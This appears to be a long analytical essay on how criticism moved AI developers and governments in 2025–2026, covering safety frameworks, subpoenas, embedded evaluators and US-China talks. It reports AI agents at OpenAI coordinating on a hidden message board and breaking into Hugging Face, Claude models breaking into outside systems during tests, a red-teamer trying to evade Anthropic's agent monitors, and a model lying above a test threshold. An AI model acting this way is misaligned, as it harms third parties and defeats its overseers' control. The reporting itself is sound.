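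About six weeks after releasing Grok 4, xAI published a safety report on the model and a full safety framework, which was six months late by Gallagher's count. xAI had just signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it also had a regulatory reason to publish.

Under the framework, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. The critics got the documents they had asked for, but the limit did not stop xAI's next release, so this looks like symbolic compliance. The documents were still useful, because outsiders could not have caught xAI exceeding the limit if it hadn't published both the limit and the score.

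### Subpoenas for OpenAI's critics

In 2025 OpenAI also subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, legally ordering them to hand over evidence, according to NBC News. It used a lawsuit brought by Musk, one of its co-founders, to do this. Musk was suing to stop OpenAI from restructuring, which it wanted to do so that its for-profit business could raise money more easily.

In August a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, the top lawyer at Encode, a small group campaigning for California's law on safety frameworks. Calvin made this public in October, saying OpenAI had demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using an unrelated lawsuit to intimidate the bill's supporters. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for a list of everyone the group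 had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Encode and the Midas Project denied taking Musk's money. Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about funding, but less well for the demand for messages with legislators about a bill. Lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get, so the breadth of the demands doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone.

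Whatever OpenAI's motive, the subpoenas took up small groups' time and cost them legal fees. Johnston also said that insurers had turned the Midas Project down because of the dispute. As with the reprisals against people who complained to the UN, the critics were much easier to hurt than those they criticised. But the best-known recipients, Encode and the Midas Project, went on criticising developers, and California's governor signed the bill in September 2025. OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, said publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great".

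Calvin later got a very different reply from Anthropic. In October 2026 he published nine criticisms of the company, ranging from its spending on computing power to its lobbying. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thanked Calvin, conceded that some of the examples were mistakes and defended the rest. The exchange shows that developers can answer the same critic without lawyers, but a polite reply takes little effort and doesn't show that Anthropic will change its conduct.

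### Break-ins, a resignation and an essay

The largest wave of criticism came in 2026, after AI models had done damage. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's models had access to a shared message board during months of training, and OpenAI learned this only after the break-in. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests.

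Within about a week of the break-in, 1,224 employees of frontier AI developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately, in case that became necessary. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, reports that shortly after publication the signatories included 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Amodei signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Endorsing it was easy because the signatories accused no company of anything and asked for preparations, not a slowdown.

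On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate but did not call it fake. He said that researchers who could see the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

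Anthropic's response was unusual in that Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on making models behave as intended, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. His reply made it hard for Anthropic to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

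*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes legislators already begging the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI, less than two months before the midterm elections. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and ban the most advanced AI.

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) summarises its three proposals: developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it did at once and regardless of what its rivals did.

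Amodei's rivals replied to his essay within nine hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that developers needed to "pace the frontier" and promised outside evaluators similar access at OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. He had told *Fortune* this the day before, so he was not responding to the essay.

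Some critics saw the essay as self-serving. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were either an attempt to shape regulation in their favour or an election stunt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

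### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use.

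OpenAI then published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. The company chose METR and three other organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It gave them narrower access than Altman had promised.

| | Anthropic (METR) | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad access to internal tools | A set topic for each organisation |
| Length | Described by Amodei as ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
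| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo can speak freely only with pre-approved staff |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | Apollo publishes its own reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |

Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like contract work than a check on the company.

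Critics complained within two days. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said the programme met its commitments under an accord that developers had signed at the White House, but it did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat from the promise, though he welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to set it up.

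Anthropic's evaluators soon showed why access to unpublished data matters. In August the company had said publicly that AI was making its research faster, though less than twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic sounded less sure of this in the unpublished version. Its central estimate was just under 2, and it described a figure above 2 as plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Outside graders could not have discovered this from the published version.

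METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, reports that most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Readers can't check this judgement properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that the details could have shown other developers how to speed up.

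Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only a written report from the company. The researchers studying the pace of development had seen internal training data, and they had to leave out more.

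Karpf's more basic objection is that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access whenever it liked, whereas banks tolerate resident inspectors because the law requires them. Karpf also expects evaluators to be outmatched by better-paid company staff or to end up applying for jobs at the company. METR's published doubts about the early warning threshold are some evidence of independence so far, but they don't show what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should stop training a valuable model.

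### What moved the two companies?

TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* says the chief executives suddenly began supporting a slowdown after Coxon resigned. The timing fits, but Amodei had held similar views for months. In June he had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics was moving too slowly for AI, and in July he had signed the employees' letter. Coxon's post therefore seems more likely to have affected when Amodei published the essay than what he believed.

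Outside access to Anthropic also began before Coxon's resignation. METR had been reviewing the company's risk reports since October 2025, and in March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to evade Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. The detailed study of how fast Anthropic was developing its models started on 12 August, almost a month before the resignation. In the autumn, Anthropic added a public promise of continuing access and gave up its veto over METR's reports.

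Coxon had not asked for evaluators. The case for them rested largely on the incidents. In July, METR published a list of the access that outside investigators would need after an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem behind that incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

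The most immediate pressure on OpenAI was probably Anthropic's promise. Altman offered employee-like access on the same day as Amodei, about seven weeks after the Hugging Face break-in became public. Once Anthropic had committed itself, silence from OpenAI would have looked like a refusal, so competition between the companies helped the critics.

Expected regulation gave both companies a further motive. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Lawsuits are a weaker explanation. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, two months after Altman's promise and on the same day OpenAI announced its assessors. The company may, however, have expected legal trouble for some time.

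There were so many pressures at once that nobody can say how much of the result was due to criticism. The promise of employee-like access did not come until seven weeks after the first incidents, which suggests that something later mattered. That could have been Coxon's post, the further incidents, the threat from Congress or all of them together. Coxon might also have attracted far less attention without the break-ins, which had just given people an example of what he was warning about.

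There is clearer evidence that the incidents themselves led OpenAI to interrupt its work. According to Mowshowitz, Altman had said by late July, before Coxon's post and the rush in Congress, that the company had at least partly halted work so that it could fix problems with its models' behaviour.

### Cheap and costly concessions

Developers have given critics documents and contract terms much more readily than they have given up time or control.

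| Dispute | Concession | Likely cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit terms | Dropped a contract clause | Very low |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Published a report late | Low |
| Grok 4 | Published a report and a safety framework | Low |
| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Gave METR deep access and gave up its veto | Moderate |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Gave four organisations limited access | Low to moderate |
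| Calls to slow development | Public agreement, but no agreed limits on the pace | Low so far |

A careful developer can publish a safety report with little extra work, because it has already done the tests and only has to write them up. Publishing is harder if the tests were never done or went badly. Giving outside evaluators access is riskier, because the developer doesn't know in advance what they will find. METR's report on Anthropic led to new calls for regulation, according to NPR. Redactions reduce the commercial part of that risk but also make the report less useful to the public.

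Delay is the concession that sets a developer back most, and it does so even more as progress speeds up. If a developer starts improving its models twice as fast, it loses as much progress in a three-month delay as it used to lose in six months. In the earlier rule, C, the cost of changing, therefore rises just as critics become most worried. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed.

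Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted delays, though neither clearly did so in response to shaming. Amodei lists the late release of Anthropic's Mythos model among the steps that cost the company money. OpenAI put off its sale of shares, but it may also have had commercial reasons, since Karpf describes Anthropic as beating it in the market at the time. By October, METR had found no sign that Anthropic's development was slowing, but Amodei had proposed a joint slowdown, without promising that Anthropic would slow down alone.

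### Criticism that got no result

These cases are well known partly because developers changed something in response. Suppose critics make 40 specific complaints, and developers change something after 8 of them, or 20%. If journalists later write about 6 of those 8 complaints but only 4 of the other 32, readers will know of 10 complaints, and developers will have changed something after 6 of them, or 60%.

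Complaints that led to no change are easy to find. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for hacking ability. Gallagher argues that OpenAI's safety framework then required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI's safety report acknowledged that the company's measures might not appear to meet the required standard. When critics objected, OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, an ability OpenAI had no robust way of measuring. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was unambiguous, but no independent body could settle the dispute.

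Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody knows whether stricter safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex would have prevented this, but it was the kind of danger the critics had worried about. An attack on another company was much harder for OpenAI to ignore than a technical complaint about one clause.

Protests with larger demands have done no better in the short term. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer paused. In September 2025 protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those in London wanted Hassabis to say that his company would stop developing frontier models if its rivals did too, but he did not do so during the strike. A year later he endorsed Amodei's call for coordinated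 pacing. There is no evidence that the hunger strike influenced him, but no one could have ruled out a delayed effect after only a month.

The record also leaves out private successes. A developer that fixes a problem after a quiet complaint has no reason to announce it, and the person who complained may have promised confidentiality. Retaliation attracts publicity, so the subpoenas may make developers seem more hostile to critics than they usually are. Researchers could get a fairer estimate of how developers respond by listing complaints when critics make them, before anyone knows the result. The Midas Project's public tracker comes close, because it records apparent breaches of safety promises whether or not the developer responds, though its staff choose which breaches to investigate.

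## Should critics single out the developer that promises the most on safety?

Anthropic received the highest grade in the AI Safety Index of July 2026. In November a coalition of scientists, lawyers and campaigners said it was "not a safe AI company". Their statement named no other developer, although xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral had all received an F. Critics with limited time often have to choose whether to press a company that has made promises and might keep them, or companies that have promised little and may be doing worse.

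### Why critics choose the company with the most to lose

In *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (2007), David Baron and Daniel Diermeier model how activists choose a company to target. In the model, a campaign consists of a demand, a promised reward if the company meets it and a threat of harm if it refuses. Companies can act in advance to make themselves less likely targets.

Activists might pass over the worst offender if a more careful developer is more likely to give way. Suppose a campaign has a 50% chance of making a careful developer improve safety by 2 units, and a 10% chance of making a careless developer improve it by 8. Targeting the careful developer gains 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit on average, while targeting the careless one gains 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. If the careless developer's chance of giving way rises to 15%, it becomes the better target, because the average gain is then 0.15 ×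 8 = 1.2.

Anthropic will probably give way to public criticism more readily than most developers. It uses its reputation for safety to attract staff, customers and investors, so it has more to lose when critics damage that reputation. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community. About a tenth of its staff signed the July letter on slowing AI development. These employees may side with critics in internal arguments.

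Anthropic has also published enough promises for critics to cite when it falls short. Critics can't show that a developer broke a promise to pause if it never made one. In Tingley and Tomz's climate experiments, criticism did the most damage to a government that had partly kept its word.

The careful company may also be more dangerous than the calculation assumes. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. A company with the most capable models could do more damage despite good safeguards than a weaker rival with poor ones. In that case, the figure of 2 units in the example should be much higher.

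Critics may also want to stop others from trusting a company too much. Members of Congress take Anthropic's ideas seriously partly because they think of it as the responsible developer. If that reputation is undeserved, showing this publicly could lead to better laws even if Anthropic changes nothing.

The drawback is that when a company gives in, other campaigners learn that pressure works on it. It may then face more campaigns than a stubborn rival, which gives every company a reason to seem stubborn.

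### How companies learn to keep quiet

Criticising a fairly open company can also make companies less open. In *Greenwash*, Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell (2011) model a company that decides how much to reveal about its environmental record, and a campaign group that may audit the company and punish it for hiding part of the truth. They find that, under certain conditions, the threat of punishment makes the company reveal less.

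An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen to an AI developer. Suppose a developer has run two safety tests, one with a good result and one with a bad result. Publishing the good result would improve its reputation by 5, and publishing the bad one would damage it by 7. If the developer publishes only the good result, critics have a 50% chance of finding out about the other test and penalising the developer.

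| What the developer publishes | Penalty of 4 for hiding the bad result | Penalty of 16 | Penalty of 16, and silence costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both results | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Only the good result | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Best choice | Only the good result | Nothing | Both results |

With the smaller penalty, publishing only the good result is worth 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3. The larger penalty reduces this to 5 − 0.5 × 16 = −3, so the developer publishes nothing. The critics have stopped the selective disclosure, but the public now knows less.

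Critics can avoid this outcome by penalizing silence too, as the last column shows. Graders do this by giving a company no credit for results it hasn't published, and laws do it by requiring disclosure. Critics could instead go easier on developers that volunteer bad news. If the penalty for publishing the bad result were 4 instead of 7, publishing both would be worth 1, and the developer would prefer that to silence even if silence carried no penalty.

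There is some direct evidence that companies keep quiet for this reason. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 people from 13 companies about why their employers had put more effort into problems such as biased algorithms. One worked at a social media company that was making such an effort but was too afraid of bad publicity to talk about it or do anything that would make it visible.

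Only one interviewee reported this, and the researchers found participants partly through their own contacts, so the study can't show how common the problem is. But all 16 interviewees said that fear of bad press was a major motive for their companies. Several kept lists of other companies' failures to show their managers, and one called this their most effective argument. Criticism may therefore make a company do more work on safety while revealing less of it.

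Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project gave a similar warning in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*. A campaign group had criticised AI developers' safety frameworks in advertisements that quoted the developers' leaders on the risk of extinction. Johnston thought leaders should talk about this risk and might stop if campaigners used their words against them. He preferred the approach of animal welfare groups, which publicly commend a restaurant chain for a useful promise even when they want much more from it. Rivals can then see that companies face less criticism when they make progress.

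One reader replied that the public has a right to know when a company's leaders think their product might kill everyone, and would reasonably ask why they are building it. Another thought company leaders would never go quiet, because they want to keep control of the public debate. The interviews also cast some doubt on Johnston's use of praise, since good press did not seem to motivate companies much. But the example above doesn't depend on praise, because critics only need to attack an honest but disappointing report less harshly than a missing one.

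### What Anthropic conceded, defended and changed

Critics had several specific complaints about Anthropic's conduct in 2026. In February it rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its commitment to slow or stop development on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Critics have a strong case here, because a promise to pause only matters when pausing would hurt the developer. But a developer that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or abandoned similar promises.

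Anthropic also wrote to Congress about its Claude models' break-ins during tests. It blamed the test setup and played down the idea that the models had "misaligned goals", meaning aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic later backed away from this position. Its researchers had judged the models' behaviour misaligned in their published September assessment of the incidents, so legislators got a more reassuring account than the public did.

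In mid-October somebody leaked a draft law on AI safety that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The draft would have replaced parts of state law with federal rules. It would also have let the US Department of Commerce ask a court to block a dangerous model, but critics thought the department would have to meet too high a standard of proof.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the wording on state laws to make clear that states would keep a role in matters such as setting standards for independent evaluators. He was open to changing the level of risk at which the rules applied, which Anthropic had copied from Californian law. He defended the principle that a court should apply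 a meaningful standard before blocking a model, but accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government could never get one blocked.

Mowshowitz objected that Cimino had compared AI to workplace and chemical hazards, where a mistake is rarely irreversible. He thinks the government should be able to withdraw a model first and argue about it afterwards. He also pointed out that the government's only information from inside the company might come from an evaluator the developer chose.

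Nathan Calvin of Encode also found the reply inadequate. On 19 October he published the nine criticisms of Anthropic that Amodei answered two days later. In Mowshowitz's summary, the criticisms fall into groups that received very different answers.

| Criticism | Amodei's answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips and computing power, and using AI to speed up AI research | Ordinary business that predates his call for a slower pace | Nothing |
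| Dropping the commitment to pause | Anthropic needed flexibility | Nothing |
| Adding a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on models used inside the company | Anthropic needed flexibility | Nothing |
| The letter to Congress | Anthropic could have handled it better | Anthropic had walked it back |
| Saying that "you can't do safety from second place" | Anthropic could have handled it better | Nothing, and Amodei repeated much of the idea |
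| The draft law | Anthropic could have handled it better | Anthropic promised to revise some of the wording |

Amodei conceded most about what Anthropic had said to legislators and the public, and least about how it develops AI. Even his concession on "second place" was limited, because in the same reply he argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry far more effectively from the frontier. He calls this strategy a "race to the top".

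Amodei also listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February but let only a small group of cyber-defence partners use them until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking and released them generally. Amodei thought this delay had probably used up much of a several-month lead. He also said that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons were so strict that rivals sometimes used them as a selling point against the company.

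The list resembles the good works that companies announce after a boycott, except that Anthropic made these decisions before Calvin's criticism and most of them concern the danger that critics worry about. They are good evidence that Anthropic's interest in safety isn't only for show, though Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions. They don't resolve the complaint about the pause commitment, because delaying one model doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay the next.

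In October, Cimino described the process behind the draft law as a routine translation of Anthropic's proposals. Amodei conceded more on 7 December. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he had not read it and that his team had gone beyond its intended task. Seven weeks of criticism may have prompted this fuller admission, but it concerns how the draft came about and doesn't commit Anthropic to supporting a stronger law.

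### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a much larger group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also said it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".

The organiser, a San Francisco nonprofit called the Center for AI Safety, described the signatories as a "rare coalition" in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Constantin notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) that accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside safety researchers.

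That breadth made it harder for Anthropic to dismiss the signatories as one faction, but also made them harder to satisfy. A safety researcher might welcome a promise to pause, while an accelerationist would probably dislike it. The statement ends by urging people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" and doesn't specify anything the company should do. It condemns Anthropic itself as well as its actions, which Terman would call stigmatising. Anthropic had little reason to think that any particular concession would end the criticism.

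Anthropic seems not to have answered the statement directly. Ten days later Nolan quoted a spokesperson who repeated the "race to the top" argument and said the company remained true to its vision. By contrast, critics who had objected to particular clauses of the draft law got a detailed reply within days and a promise to change some of those clauses. The comparison suggests that specific complaints work better, but it isn't a fair test, because rewording a draft is easy and securities law limits what a company can safely say while it is selling shares.

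The timing suggests that the organisers wanted to reach investors, but the statement had no obvious effect on them. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Its value later fell towards $1 trillion, but investors were selling AI shares in general, so the fall is weak evidence that the statement affected them. Anthropic's own prospectus had already warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so those who read it and still bought shares were unlikely to change their minds because critics agreed with it.

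The prospectus also shows that Anthropic was still talking about extreme risks, which Johnston had feared developers might stop doing. This is weak evidence, because companies that sell shares to the public have a legal duty to disclose serious risks. According to Nate Soares's *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Amodei was less forthcoming in a September interview. When the journalist Anderson Cooper asked whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei turned to the resignation of Jacob Coxon and said that Coxon's main concerns were not about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that account almost immediately.

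Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a signatory of the statement, argues that anyone who builds a dangerous technology in the belief that others would build it less safely must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He doesn't claim to know whether building it for that reason is wrong. His standard is harder for Anthropic to reject than a comparison with its rivals, because it starts from what Anthropic's leaders say they believe. It also requires a smaller sacrifice than pausing alone, since Amodei could speak more plainly about the danger without delaying any model.

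Anthropic's defence depends on whether its position at the frontier makes other developers safer. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices. OpenAI's promise to admit outside evaluators is a plausible example. But CA23 believes that Anthropic plans to build a lead and then use it for safety research, and expects that lead to be less than a month. If CA23 is right, staying in front would leave very little time for the safety research that is supposed to justify the race.

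Johnston signed the statement too, despite his earlier warning. His position is partly consistent, because he had argued against punishing companies for inadequate progress, whereas Anthropic had withdrawn a promise. But the statement also uses Anthropic's warnings about self-improving AI against it, which is close to the tactic he had criticised.

### Do harsh critics help moderate ones?

Some campaigners defend harsh attacks because they may make milder critics look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, using two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, and the researchers varied whether a second group in the same movement was radical.

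When a radical group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, support for the moderate group increased. Radical demands did not have this effect. People who had read about these tactics saw the moderate group as less extreme, although its description had not changed, and so identified with it more.

These results give little support to the idea that the MisAnthropic Statement helped moderate critics. The signatories used harsh words, but publishing a statement is a conventional tactic. So is a peaceful protest like the one on 19 November, when more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on self-improving AI. The experiments also measured public support for a campaign group. They could not detect other reasons a company may have for negotiating with moderates, such as fear of what the radicals will do next.

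Johnston also argues that extreme action on an issue may make small reforms more acceptable, but that attacking a small reform probably makes that reform less likely. In his experience campaigning for cage-free eggs, activists who called them a scam reinforced a myth that the change was meaningless. He was defending his own campaign and had no comparison group, but the distinction is sensible. Demanding a ban on frontier AI may make outside evaluators seem like a modest request, while calling the evaluators a sham gives a developer less reason to let them in.

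Researchers could test this by showing some people a harsh attack on Anthropic's character, others an attack on its evaluators, and others neither. They could then ask everyone for their opinion of a less open rival and whether developers should have to give evaluators access.

### The developers that escape

How people view less open rivals matters because criticism of one company can help its competitors. If Amodei is right about how rivals use Anthropic's safeguards to sell against it, Anthropic already loses some business over them. If it also receives most of the blame for the industry's broken promises, being careful hurts both its sales and its reputation. A developer deciding whether to publish a new safety commitment could reasonably conclude that it would be better off not publishing one.

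Developers that stay silent on safety still face some pressure. The Future of Life Institute gives them low grades, and laws in California and Europe now require some disclosure whether or not a company has promised it. These measures penalize silence, as in the earlier example. They do less to protect promises that go beyond the law, such as a commitment to pause, because critics can't accuse a company of breaking a promise it never made.

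Critics can reduce the problem by holding every developer to the same standard and singling out Anthropic only for what it alone did. The letter to Congress and the draft law were Anthropic's own, but at least four developers retreated from pausing. Critics could have named all four and asked each to restore its promise if the others did the same. That would have disadvantaged each company less than a unilateral pause, and Anthropic could have agreed without giving up its place at the frontier.

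## Has public criticism moved governments towards AI agreements?

Developers say they can't slow down unless their rivals do too. A government could remove that excuse by imposing the same rule on all of them, and an agreement between governments could cover foreign rivals. Critics therefore press governments as well as companies. In 2025 the United States repeatedly rejected proposals for shared rules. In autumn 2026 it reached two understandings on AI with China and one with six companies, none legally binding.

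### Refusals under criticism

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement calling for AI to be open, ethical, safe and trustworthy. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The British government said it did not sign because the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

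The UK looked like the easier of the two to shame because it had hosted the first of these summits in 2023 and presented itself as a leader on AI safety. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, warned that the refusal put that reputation at risk, but the government did not reverse it. Three days after the summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Governments rarely plan such a change in three days, so this probably wasn't a reaction to the criticism. The criticism seems to have made the government neither more nor less cooperative.

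A year later, both countries endorsed the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi. The critics probably deserve little credit for this, because the hosts had found a text that the US could endorse without changing its position. The declaration relied on voluntary initiatives, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the same summit that the US totally rejected global governance of AI.

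Kratsios had taken the same position at the UN Security Council in September 2025, when he rejected efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". Two days earlier, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, had called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. They accused no particular government, so the call was closer to a petition than to shaming. It can't have hardened the American position much, because Vance had already said similar things in Paris.

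Campaigners have been more willing to name governments over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. Since 2013 a coalition of campaign groups has pressed for a treaty and publicly criticised the states that oppose one. The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on these weapons in each of the last three years with results in the table. These resolutions encourage talks but do not ban any weapons.

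| Vote in the General Assembly | For | Against | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | For |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | For |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | Against |

The American vote moved away from what the campaigners wanted, but the change of president in January 2025 explains this better than irritation with critics does. The earlier votes weren't much of a success for shaming either, because President Biden's government voted for talks but opposed a binding treaty and promoted a voluntary declaration on military AI instead.

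The American government lost little by refusing in any of these cases. Allies that had signed the Paris statement did not punish the US for staying out, and many of Trump's supporters approve when he rebuffs international bodies. In terms of the earlier rule, S (the harm from continued criticism) was small and D (the gain from defiance) may have been large.

### A dialogue and a warning channel

Trump seemed no keener on shared rules when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on the first day of talks he said "Super Intelligence", his preferred name for AI, would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added that China wanted the same. Xi said that day that AI must always remain under human control (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*,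 ABC News, 2026), so Trump's account of China's position was incomplete at best.

At the end of the visit, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The White House wrote "super intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI", and it promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text says "in November".

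The two texts leave out most of the details the channel would need to work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents are serious enough to report or what a government would have to tell the other side. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

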